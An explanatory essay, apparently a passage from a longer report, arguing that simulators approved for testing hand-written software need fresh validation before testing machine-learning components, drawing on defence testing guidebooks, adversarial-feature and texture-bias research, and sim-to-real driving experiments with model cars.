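# Re-validating simulators before they are used to test machine-learning systems

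## What it means to validate a simulator for a particular use

A simulator is a computer program that imitates part of the world. Engineers use simulators to test machines and software without exposing them to real conditions. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) reports that many industries, including carmaking, made substantial use of simulation in the 1990s to understand how their products perform.

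An inaccurate simulator leads to bad decisions, so organisations that depend on one usually check it against reality and then formally approve it. They developed these practices for testing hand-written software. A growing share of the software they now test includes components trained on data, and existing simulator approvals may not hold for it.

### Why engineers simulate at all

The *system under test* is the component or whole system whose behaviour testers are evaluating. They can always run it for real, which is called a live test, but they soon reach the limit of how many live tests they can run. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that its system fails in fewer than one run in 10,000. If the runs are independent and none fails, the team needs about 30,000 of them, the number n at which (1 − 1/10,000)^n drops to 0.05. If one run fails, the team needs about 47,000 in total. A change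 to the software can set the count back to zero, and the result holds only for the mix of conditions in which the runs took place.

Few organisations can run 30,000 real-world trials. According to a 2023 National Academies report on how the US Air Force tests AI, the Air Force's 412th Test Wing carried out more than 7,400 missions a year, of which just over 1,900 were test missions.

The usual approach is to do most of the testing in simulation and use live tests to check the simulator. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes one such procedure from the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. Testers simulate thousands of cases and measure performance statistically against the required standard. They then run the real system in selected corner cases, which are unusual combinations of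 conditions at the edges of what the system can handle, to see whether its behaviour matches the simulation.

Danger is the other big reason to use a simulator. *V&V of machine learning-based systems using simulators*, from VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, notes that a simulator can produce rare and hazardous situations that would never occur on a test track, and that physically testing an unfinished vehicle puts the testers at risk. A simulator also shortens development, because programmers learn within minutes whether a change broke something. According to the US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), defence testers commonly use simulation when a live test of the whole system would be unsafe, infeasible or prohibitively expensive.

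A good enough simulator may not exist. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that some systems are "too dangerous to test live, but too difficult to simulate credibly". It proposes treating such a system roughly as hospitals treat junior doctors, by fielding its least risky capability first, under supervision, and having it record what it would have done with the riskier ones. This alternative to simulation is slow, and it still puts the system into the field before anyone has tested all of it.

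### Verification, validation, accreditation

Checking and approving a simulator involves three activities. *Verification* checks whether the simulator implements its specification correctly. *Validation* checks whether it represents the real world accurately enough for a stated use. *Accreditation* is the official decision to allow its use for a stated purpose. Defence documents abbreviate the three activities as VV&A, and modelling and simulation as M&S.

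Suppose the vehicle in a simulator is specified to brake at two metres per second squared on dry concrete. Verification means checking that the code computes that figure correctly, while validation requires measuring the real vehicle's deceleration on dry concrete. A simulator can pass verification but fail validation if the programmers correctly implemented a wrong number.

Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on the stated use. Suppose measurements show that simulated and real stopping points differ by up to 20 centimetres. The simulator is then valid for deciding whether the vehicle stops a metre short of a kerb, but not for deciding whether it can dock at a parcel locker that tolerates five centimetres of error. Nobody can therefore validate a simulator in general. The claim that a simulator is valid has a definite meaning only if it includes the *intended use*: the decision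 people want to make, the system it concerns, and the range of conditions they care about. Tolk, Lane and colleagues (2021) make the related point that trust in simulation results requires a valid simulation, the right data and the right context of use.

*Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a set of slides, describes three errors people can make when deciding whether to use a simulator, a classification it credits to the simulation researcher Balci. They may reject a valid simulator, which wastes money and is the less serious mistake. They may use an invalid one because the checks were faulty. Or they may use one that is irrelevant to their problem, which the slides class separately as a mistake of accreditation, with the risk falling on whoever gave the approval. This can happen even if the earlier validation was flawless, because that validation was for a different use. If approvals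 for conventional software do not carry over to trained software, people who rely on them will make this third error.

### How a simulator drives the system it tests

A simulator used to test software mainly produces inputs. A *simulation driver* is the simulation that generates inputs to run the system under test (the name has nothing to do with driving a car). It tracks the state of an imaginary world, such as where the road and people are and how fast everything moves. At each time step, it computes what the system's sensors would report in that state and sends that data to the system, which responds as it would in the field.

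In an *open-loop* test, the driver sends a sequence of inputs fixed in advance, regardless of how the system responds, and testers compare the system's outputs with the right answers. In a *closed-loop* test, the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. The imaginary world has state x(t) at tick t. The driver computes an observation o(t) = S(x(t)), the system outputs an action a(t) = P(o(t)), and the driver updates the state to x(t+1) = F(x(t), a(t)). The cycle then repeats. Here S is the simulated sensors, P is the system under test, and F is the simulated physics, including the behaviour of other people and vehicles.

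In an open-loop test, an error in S affects one observation at a time. In a closed-loop test, a slightly wrong observation can lead to a slightly wrong action, which changes where the system ends up and therefore what it observes next. Small errors may cancel out or grow, and you can't tell which if you validate S only on single observations.

Testers must also decide how much of the real system to include. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the system's actual software runs on an ordinary computer and everything else is simulated. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing also includes the real processor that the product will carry, and perhaps its sensors or motors. Either arrangement can run open-loop or closed-loop. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that testing anything other than the actual software on its intended operating system and processors risks missing important failure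 modes.

The Weapons Analysis Facility, a US torpedo-testing installation, is an example of the hardware version. According to *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (2016), a slide deck on defence testing, the facility connects to a torpedo's real guidance and control sections and simulates their acoustic environment, with sonar propagation, ocean features and submarine targets. Shots in the water are costly, and the facility serves mainly as a test bed for new software. Its computers cannot reproduce full ocean conditions, which has limited how accurately it predicts real results.

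A last choice is the *connection point*, the place in the processing chain where simulated data replace real data. A driver can supply raw sensor readings, such as every pixel of a camera image, or skip the sensors and supply something the software would normally have worked out from them, such as a list of detected objects. Supplying the list is far less work, and for many purposes it works just as well.

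### An invented delivery robot

In this invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels along pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour. Its planner, a program of hand-written rules, steers it. Ten times a second, the planner receives a list of nearby objects, each with a type, position, speed and size, and applies rules such as "stop if a pedestrian's predicted path comes within 1.5 metres of yours". On the street, a laser scanner and more hand-written code produce this list. In the simulator, the driver writes the list directly from its own record of where everything is. The tests are closed-loop and software-in-the-loop, and the connection point is the object list.

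To validate its simulator, the invented company made 200 runs on real streets, recreated each run in simulation, and found that the simulated robot stopped within 20 centimetres of where the real one had. The company's safety board then accredited the simulator only for deciding whether a new version of the rule-based planner may begin supervised street trials in daylight, on dry pavements, at normal speed.

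The simulator also draws the street on a screen so that engineers can watch the simulation. Nobody compared the drawing with footage from a real street, and there was no reason to, since the planner never received the drawing.

Now the company wants to replace the laser scanner with a cheap camera and a neural network that finds pedestrians in the images. The simulator is already approved and produces images, so it seems that feeding them to the new detector would take only an afternoon.

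### What changes when a component is trained

The new detector is a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To build such a detector, developers collect many street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. They start with a program that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and have it guess where the pedestrians are. A training procedure measures how far each guess is from the human marking and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. After many rounds, the program finds pedestrians in photographs it has never processed before. Computer-vision systems can have hundreds of millions of parameters, as the Department of Defense notes, and the individual numbers generally have no straightforward interpretation. The Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets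 procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, also distinguishes hand-coded decision logic from logic that a system derives from patterns in its training data. It adds that several training runs on the same data can produce different results.

The words "model" and "validation" have different meanings in machine learning and simulation. In machine learning, a model is the trained program, while in simulation it is the description of the world inside the simulator. Machine-learning developers set aside a validation dataset, usually similar to the training data, and use it to tune the program while they are building it. Validating a simulator means comparing it with reality. A team that reports "we validated the model" may therefore have done either of these unrelated tasks, and the delivery company needs both.

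### Where the claim comes from

The warning that an existing approval may not cover such a component comes from US defence testing. In May 2024, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released four frameworks for testing AI. According to the announcement (CDAO, 2024), they address the AI model itself, its interaction with people, its integration with other systems, and its performance in real-world scenarios, which the military calls operational testing.

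Section 2.3.4 of the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, published in February 2025, summarizes the operational framework. According to that section, simulation can help make early tests more realistic, but "currently M&S applications are not yet ready for mission-informed testing of AIECs". AIECs are AI-enabled products, and mission-informed testing means testing them under realistic conditions of use from as early in development as possible. Simulations that testers have already checked and approved for conventional systems "will likely need to go through a new VV&A process" (verification, validation and accreditation) before anyone uses them to test AI-enabled products.

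This is thin support for such a broad claim. The wording is the department's paraphrase of another office's framework, is qualified by "likely", and comes without an experiment, example or citation. The remark about readiness is also a judgement about the tools available in 2024 or early 2025, so it could go out of date even if the underlying argument does not change. A later chapter of the guidebook, on simulation for machine learning, briefly gives a reason, which is that learned components may be sensitive to features of their input that are irrelevant to people and to traditional algorithms. It also warns that building such simulations and taking them through VV&A could be a "lengthy, complex, and expensive technical effort", but still recommends planning for simulation as early as possible because live testing alone will not be enough.

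The claim is also ambiguous. On a weak reading, it is true by definition. Approval is always for an intended use, and a new component changes the system, so somebody has to make a new decision. For the invented robot, the safety board might simply meet, look over the 200 street runs, find them still relevant and sign again. On the strong reading, the board should not sign, because the old runs are no evidence of how the camera detector will behave when it receives simulated pictures. Only the strong reading would justify a long and expensive effort, and it needs more support than the definition of accreditation. It depends on whether differences between simulated and real input affect learned components but not hand-written software.

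## Why approval for conventional software does not carry over

On the strong reading of the warning, old test runs are no evidence of how a trained component will behave in the simulator. The argument for this has four premises, in which x is the component's input, such as a camera image or a list of objects.

1. Conventional code responds to its input through a few quantities that its authors chose. Call them f(x).
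2. The existing validation showed that f(x) is about the same for simulated input as for the matching real input.
3. A learned component responds to other quantities, g(x). Training picked them, and the developers mostly don't know what they are.
4. Two inputs can agree on f(x) and disagree on g(x).

If all this is true, the existing validation does not show whether the learned component will behave in the simulator as it does on the street. The simulator might still suit the new component if its makers happened to get g(x) right, but nobody has checked whether they did.

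The Department of Defense gives a brief version of this argument in section 3.3 of its AI guidebook, where its concern is high-dimensional features. A feature here is any quantity computable from the input, and a high-dimensional one depends on many input numbers at once, such as a faint pattern across thousands of pixels. The Department first writes of a "potential sensitivity" to such features, and in its next point, about timing, describes machine-learning systems as "often sensitive" to them. It cites no evidence for either statement, so the support has to come from machine-learning research.

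### What hand-written code takes from its input

Suppose a warehouse cart follows a white line painted on a dark floor. Its program keeps the pixels brighter than a fixed threshold, averages their horizontal positions and steers towards the result. A colour image x of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers, which the program reduces to a single number, f(x). The steering command is a function h of that number, so any two images with the same f(x) produce the same command. Scuffs and the grain of the concrete make no difference unless they are brighter than the threshold. A simulator that draws a flat white stripe on a flat grey floor may therefore be good enough to test this program. An engineer can find out by reading the code, working out what f is, and comparing its values on real and simulated images.

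The invented delivery robot is an even easier case because its rule-based planner never receives an image, so f(x) is just the object list. The company compared simulated and real stopping points, not the lists themselves, and stopping points also depend on the planner's rules and the robot's brakes. Agreement within 20 centimetres is good evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for that planner, but a different planner might react more strongly to the same small errors in the list.

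The argument concerns only learned components, whether or not anyone calls the software AI. The Department's guidebook uses the term "procedural AI" for expert systems, search techniques and other programs in which people wrote the rules. It describes them as "just software", to which standard testing methods apply.

### Training picks its own quantities

Nobody specifies which quantities a learned detector computes. Training keeps whatever improves the predictions, so the detector can use a faint pattern in the pixels as readily as the outline of a leg if both predict the label equally well.

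*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this idea precise for two classes, with a label y equal to +1 or −1. It defines a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if y·φ(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if that average stays positive even under the most damaging change to each image that a preset limit allows. Researchers usually set the limit low enough that people can't see the change. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it gives robust features no advantage over others that predict the label equally well.

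They then tested whether the imperceptible features matter in practice. They took each training picture, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say cat. They altered the pixels very slightly until a standard network classified the picture as a cat, and they labelled it "cat". The resulting training set would have looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. It was right 87.9% of the time on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

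The new network could learn from almost nothing but the faint alterations, and what it learned worked on unaltered photographs. So the patterns are regularities in real photographs, and a network can classify fairly well using them alone. Some traces of visible content may have leaked into the altered pictures, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a check which found that this accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. In a harsher version of the experiment, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently misleading. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

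Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 and also found that networks learn from such pictures. But they found that some tiny alterations fool a network without exploiting any regularity in the data. These alterations exploit weaknesses specific to one trained network, and they mostly fail to fool other networks with the same design and training data but a different random start. About 86% of the alterations built to be specific to one network stopped working after a routine crop, flip, rotation or colour shift. Nobody could find such weaknesses in a component by studying its training data, and retraining the component would probably replace them with different ones.

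These experiments use alterations that a researcher optimised to make the detector fail. An ordinary renderer's errors are not designed to do this and may be far less harmful. The research therefore shows that networks can depend on imperceptible features, but not whether a typical simulator disturbs those features.

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for vision at the time, analyse an image by combining information from small patches. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how people and networks classify visibly altered pictures, which had the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the surface 77.9% of the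 time.

Another of their experiments is closer to a bad simulator. They redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which mostly preserved the large shapes but replaced the surfaces. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs had the right answer among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs and 16.4% of the redrawn pictures. A validation that compared only the large shapes would have found little difference between the two collections. Any serious simulator renders surfaces more accurately than these pictures do, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect of any particular simulator. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network design on the redrawn pictures instead, its answers matched the shape rather than the surface 81% of the time. Developers therefore have some control over g through their choice of training data.

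Some of the features that networks use are easy to see, but nobody meant the network to use them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected many cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. In a medical case, a network that looked for pneumonia in X-rays could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and then predict pneumonia fairly well from how common the disease was at each hospital. Someone building an X-ray simulator to train radiologists would have no reason to draw the token, and doctors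 would not miss it, but that network would lose one of its main sources of information.

Fine detail is another candidate. The Fourier transform splits an image into low frequencies, which are gradual changes of brightness such as light fading across a wall, and high frequencies, which are rapid changes such as the weave of a coat. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) separated the two and reported that CNNs exploit the high frequencies, which people find hard to see, so their success on new images can seem unintuitive. This is a concern for anyone who renders images for a detector, because sensor noise, lens blur and image compression all change the fine detail, and a simulator can easily get them wrong.

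### What newer models respond to

All of that research except the replication by Crawford and colleagues dates from 2018 to 2020, and much of it used designs that are now outdated. Researchers have since disputed part of it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the pictures with conflicting cues. The surface pattern covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from every part of the image. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. When they smoothed away texture, people lost about 2% of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20%, and a version of CLIP, a model trained on images together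 with text, lost 5%. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, people lost 24%, the ResNet-50 lost 72% and CLIP lost 24%. They concluded that CNNs depend mostly on local shape.

Networks of the same design also relied on different features when trained on images from different fields. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended most on texture. So g depends on the task as well as the architecture, and a team can't determine it from the model's name.

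Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reversed the conclusion about CNNs. They point out that smoothing and scrambling a picture may destroy different amounts of useful information, so a bigger loss of accuracy doesn't prove greater dependence on what was removed. They therefore used a fixed set of hand-made image statistics to estimate how well the categories could still be told apart after each treatment, and compared treatments that did equal damage by that measure. On that basis, all five CNNs they tested depended more on texture than on shape. Models also differed widely under one blur setting, where ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy and DeiT3 kept 93%. DeiT3 is a vision transformer, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image.

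This dispute matters little to someone who has to approve a simulator, because a renderer can get both texture and local shape wrong, and the existing validation compared neither.

The recent evidence on fine detail is more limited. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of several widely used image models on pictures filtered to keep only the high frequencies. A simple classifier on top of DINOv3, a model trained without human labels, averaged 56.1% accuracy over 11 datasets, which is 65% of what it reached on full images. With CLIP it reached 36.7%. Because the researchers also trained these classifiers on filtered pictures, the result shows that the models preserve fine detail, but not that a detector trained on ordinary pictures would depend on it.

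*SMSP* (2026) provides some evidence that image models depend on fine detail. It studies optical illusions in which a busy background hides written characters. A CLIP-type image model directed almost all of its attention to the characters in the original pictures, but only 59.6% in the illusions. Suppressing the high frequencies raised the figure to 73.7%. This evidence is limited because the backgrounds were designed to be confusing. *Beyond Compression* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier work arguing that attention in vision transformers progressively weakens high frequencies. If so, transformers may be less sensitive to fine detail than CNNs are.

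When a component moves from object lists to images, the simulator needs re-validating even if the new detector uses no features that people can't perceive. The existing validation covered only the quantities that hand-written code uses, which are far fewer than the ones a person uses. A detector that responded to exactly what people see would still depend on clothing, shadows and the way a coat hides a pair of legs, and the delivery company's 200 street runs contain no evidence about any of these. CLIP's results in the tests by Burgert and colleagues are close to those of people, but even a model that matched human vision would not remove the problem.

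The research on imperceptible features suggests that the detector may depend on things people don't notice. If it does, it isn't enough for the company to have a few engineers confirm that the simulated pictures look realistic.

### A calculation with two cues

An invented example shows how f can agree while g does not, and how large the effect can be. A detector has to tell pedestrians (y = +1) from lamp posts (y = −1), and the two are equally common. It has two cues, shape and fine texture. The shape cue averages +1 for pedestrians and −1 for lamp posts, with a standard deviation of 1. The texture cue averages +0.5 for pedestrians and −0.5 for lamp posts, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Within each class, the cues are normally distributed and independent.

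A hand-written rule uses shape alone and reports a pedestrian whenever the shape cue is above zero. Each class's average is one standard deviation from zero, so the rule is right 84.1% of the time. Texture has a smaller signal but much less noise, so its class averages are two standard deviations from zero, and a rule that used texture alone would be right 97.7% of the time.

The most accurate rule uses both cues and weights each by its average divided by its variance. For shape this is 1/1² = 1, and for texture it is 0.5/0.25² = 8, so the score is

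shape + 8 × texture.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, and their formula gives the same weights. A detector trained on enough real examples should learn roughly this rule. For pedestrians, the score averages 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, with a variance of 1² + 8² × 0.25² = 5. The average is 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations from zero, so the learned score is right 98.7% of the time.

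Now consider several simulators that reproduce the shape cue perfectly and differ only in texture.

| Texture in the simulator | Accuracy of the shape rule | Accuracy of the learned score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As on the real street | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| Missing (always 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Exactly +0.5 or −0.5, without noise | 84.1% | 99.99997% |
| Right averages, twice the real noise | 84.1% | 88.7% |
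| +0.5 on every object | 84.1% | 50.1% |

All of these simulators are valid for the hand-written rule, so they would all pass if the company validated them by comparing the rule's accuracy in simulation with its accuracy in reality.

With the learned score, the simulator without texture makes an excellent detector appear no better than the old rule, so the company might drop the detector. The simulator with noise-free texture makes the detector appear far better than it is, with about one error in 3.5 million compared with one in 79 on the street. Programmers could easily build such a simulator by giving each kind of object a single clean surface. With +0.5 on every object, the detector mistakes nearly every lamp post for a pedestrian, but a test that counted only missed pedestrians would find almost no errors.

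A simulator's error can therefore make a learned component look better or worse than it is. If the error always made components look worse, testers could treat the results as a lower limit on performance, but they can't do that when they know neither the direction nor the size of the error.

The calculation proves only that agreement on f does not rule out large errors on g. Its numbers were chosen to make texture informative. If texture carried little information on the real street, the learned score would hardly use it, and every simulator in the table would be nearly right.

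### Objections

Hand-written code can also be sensitive to small differences. For instance, if the delivery robot's limit is 1.5 metres and a pedestrian's predicted path passes at 1.49 metres in reality but 1.51 metres in the simulator, the real robot stops and the simulated one drives on. But the threshold is written in the code, so testers can find it and check how accurate the simulator is for distances near 1.5 metres.

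Race conditions are a better counterexample to the claim that conventional programs respond only to a few quantities their programmers chose. In a race condition, two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first. No programmer chose this dependence, it is hard to find by reading the code, and a simulator that runs the parts strictly in turn will never trigger the fault. Such exceptions to the general claim are a reason to be more careful about old approvals for conventional software, but they do not make those approvals valid for learned components.

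A more serious objection is that many learned components never receive an image. For example, a component might predict a motor's temperature from current, speed and air temperature. It can use only those three numbers, so if the old validation compared all three over the right range, most of the argument no longer applies. The learned function may still be more sensitive to its inputs than the old code in places, so an error that used to be harmless could now change the output.

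A component with few inputs also has many more if it uses their past values. Suppose the delivery company replaced its planner with a learned one that takes the last three seconds of the object list. At ten updates a second, that is 30 readings of each pedestrian's speed. Simulated pedestrians might walk at a steady pace, while the measured speed of a real one rises and falls slightly with each step. The hand-written rules used the latest speed, and this difference did not affect them. A learned planner could use the variation to tell a person from a shopping trolley, and would then behave differently in a simulator that left the variation out.

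Developers can also try to reduce g. In adversarial training, they repeatedly alter the training images in the most damaging way within a set limit, and train the network to answer correctly anyway. Ilyas and colleagues interpret this as a restriction on which features the network may use. In the two-cue example, it would correspond to a lower weight on texture. With a weight of 2 instead of 8, the learned score is 96.3% accurate in reality, 84.1% in the simulator without texture and 97.7% in the one with noise-free texture. The noise-free simulator now understates the error rate by a factor of about 1.6 instead of about 44,000. However, real accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points, and the simulator without texture still understates it by 12 points.

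Adversarial training also has limits. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed once the alterations were large enough to change the predictive features, at around 32/255 of the brightness range per pixel on CIFAR-10. A misplaced shadow in a simulator can change many pixels by more than that. They also found that some non-robust features remained in a training set from which an earlier method was supposed to have removed them. A network with ordinary training on that set classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Robust training may well reduce the gap, but it may not remove it.

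Finally, g may be less alien than the experiments with invisible alterations suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur together with visible ones, such as the fine detail on a recognisable part of an object. A simulator that reproduced the visible parts carefully might therefore reproduce some of the small patterns too. This seems plausible for simulators built from scans or photographs of real objects, but less so for ones in which an artist draws each surface. The paper also describes non-robust features that are artefacts of the dataset and independent of any robust feature, and reproducing the visible parts carefully wouldn't help with those.

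### When the old validation does carry over

The old evidence carries over if the quantities the learned component uses, g(x), depend only on the quantities the validation compared, f(x), so that g(x) = k(f(x)) for some function k throughout the new intended use. The old tolerance must also be tight enough for the new component. Agreement to within 20 centimetres may have been enough for the old rules but too loose for the learned component.

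The motor-temperature predictor could meet this condition, because a team can list its inputs and check whether the validation covered them. A camera detector can't meet it in a simulator validated on object lists, because two streets with identical lists can differ in light, clothing and paving, and therefore in the pixels the detector receives.

Evidence about parts of the simulator that the learned component doesn't change also remains valid. The robot brakes the same way whether a rule or a network issues the command, so the old braking measurements still support the simulated physics, but only for the speeds and manoeuvres that the company measured. A learned planner that brakes in short, sharp bursts could take the robot outside that range. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, likewise notes that engineers can use some aspects of conventional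 verification and validation without modification. But she lists choosing the right fidelity for an environment model among the challenges that AI components raise.

It can also help to design the system so that a simple monitor watches the learned component and overrides it when it does something dangerous. The Department of Defense suggests in a footnote that such a design may permit a detailed simulation of the monitor and a cruder one of the learned component. If the delivery company kept its laser scanner and used a hand-written rule to stop the robot before any nearby obstacle, it could reuse old evidence about that rule, provided the evidence covered the scanner's readings. The monitor would have to be independent of the camera, because if it got its distances from the new detector, it would have the same problem as the rest of the system. The old evidence also would not show how often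 the detector made the monitor step in, which matters because each stop delays deliveries.

The Department's guidebook is stricter as written. It states that all simulation used to test machine learning, from synthetic data to the integrated system, will require verification, validation and accreditation. The safety board can still base its new decision partly on old evidence. For the camera detector, that evidence would include sound measurements of braking and sound results for the rule-based planner when the object list is correct, but no comparison between simulated and real pictures.

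## Experiments on learned systems in simulation and in reality

A simulator approved for testing hand-written code could give misleading results when it supplies input to a learned component. Whether this happens in practice depends on the errors that simulators make and the components that engineers train. To find out, researchers have to give a system the same task in simulation and in reality and compare the results.

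Much of this work concerns automated driving, but less of it bears on the claim than the number of studies suggests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 peer-reviewed studies of differences between simulated and real driving tests. In 103 of them, the researchers tried to reduce the differences without setting out to measure them. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how closely the simulated images matched real ones and how the car then drove. Both are needed to show that an error in the images changed a test result, though according to the survey even both together don't prove it.

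The survey distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. It gives *false confidence* when it does not reproduce a failure that occurs in reality, and raises a *false alarm* when it produces a failure that does not occur in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, and false confidence can lead them to put a dangerous system on the road.

### A learned driver and a hand-written one in the same simulator

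The most direct test of the claim would be to run a learned component and a hand-written one in the same simulator, then repeat the runs in the real world. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came close to this with a small model car on indoor tracks.

Their learned driver was DAVE-2, an Nvidia network design that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They trained it only on real images, nearly 180,000 of them from 50 laps. Their hand-written driver used a depth sensor, which measures the distance to objects in front of the car. Its code grouped the measured points into obstacles, planned a path around them and steered along it.

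The team built the simulator as a careful copy of the real tracks. They took the lane positions from measurements, used high-resolution photographs of the floor as textures, and gave the virtual depth sensor the same resolution as the real one. They then ran each driver in up to four ways:

- entirely for real
- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data (*vehicle-in-the-loop*)
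- with the real car receiving real sensor data into which software had pasted simulated obstacles (*mixed reality*)

In the easy scenario, both obstacles stood on straight stretches in plain view. In the hard scenario, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. The third scenario used a different track in a room that was new to the network. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

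| Driver and scenario | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Hand-written, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hand-written, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
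| Hand-written, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

For the network, the simulator produced a false alarm on every run in the hard scenario and false confidence on every run in the new room. A tester who concluded from the false alarms that the simulator consistently underestimated the network's performance would have been badly wrong about the new room.

The hybrid runs show that the false alarms came from the simulated images and not the simulated physics, although the physics was poor (the simulated car's left turns had a radius about 45% too small). The real car failed all five runs when it drove on simulated images, but it never failed on real images with simulated obstacles pasted in. Because those obstacles were also computer-drawn, the network was probably reacting to something else in the rendered scene, such as the floor, the lane markings or the surroundings.

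The team also compared the images using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Fully simulated images scored just over 0.2 against matching real ones, while mixed images with pasted obstacles scored 0.93, as expected because most of each mixed image is real. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the false confidence in the new room arose because the simulator's visuals stayed the same, hiding the shift in appearance that degraded the network's performance in reality.

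The experiments had few runs. If the true failure rates in the hard scenario were equal, a split as uneven as five failures to none would occur in about one experiment in 126, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the false alarms. A split of three to none would occur in about one in ten. All three mixed-reality runs in the new room also failed, which makes the false confidence more believable.

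The simulator was also wrong about the hand-written driver, which failed half its real runs in the hard scenario and none of its simulated ones. Chance would produce a split like that in about one experiment in 13. To find the cause, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the detected ones. The driver then completed all eight runs in both settings. The typical Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, which is roughly their largest separation when you follow both in order, also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The fault was therefore in the code that found obstacles in the depth data, not in the planner. In reality this code detected some obstacles too late, and the simulator's depth data was too clean to reveal the problem.

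The simulator was good enough for a rule-based planner that received obstacle positions, but not for hand-written code that received raw sensor data. Moving the connection point would therefore have required re-validation even without a learned component. This complicates the strong reading of the warning, which contrasts learned components with hand-written ones. It suggests that the kind of input matters at least as much as whether the component is learned.

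The learned driver still did worse, with errors in two scenarios, in opposite directions. It was also harder to diagnose, because the team could replace the hand-written driver's perception with true positions but could not do this with a network that maps images directly to commands.

However, the two drivers used different sensors, which weakens the comparison. The simulated depth readings were wrong by about 10 centimetres on average, while the simulated images scored poorly on nearly every measure of similarity. The hand-written driver may have done better simply because it received better data. A cleaner experiment would give the same camera images to a hand-written lane follower and a learned one. The team acknowledge that their simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size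 cars, but did not test this.

### Damaged images on a virtual and a physical track

An earlier experiment used the same type of model car under many more conditions. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) built a virtual copy of an 11-metre track and tested three network designs that steer from camera images. In normal conditions, every network drove 50 consecutive laps without leaving the road, both in simulation and in reality.

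Even then, the real cars followed rougher paths than the simulated ones, with more frequent corrections, although the steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two settings. The researchers suggest noisier images and mechanical delays as reasons. A team that compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator was faithful.

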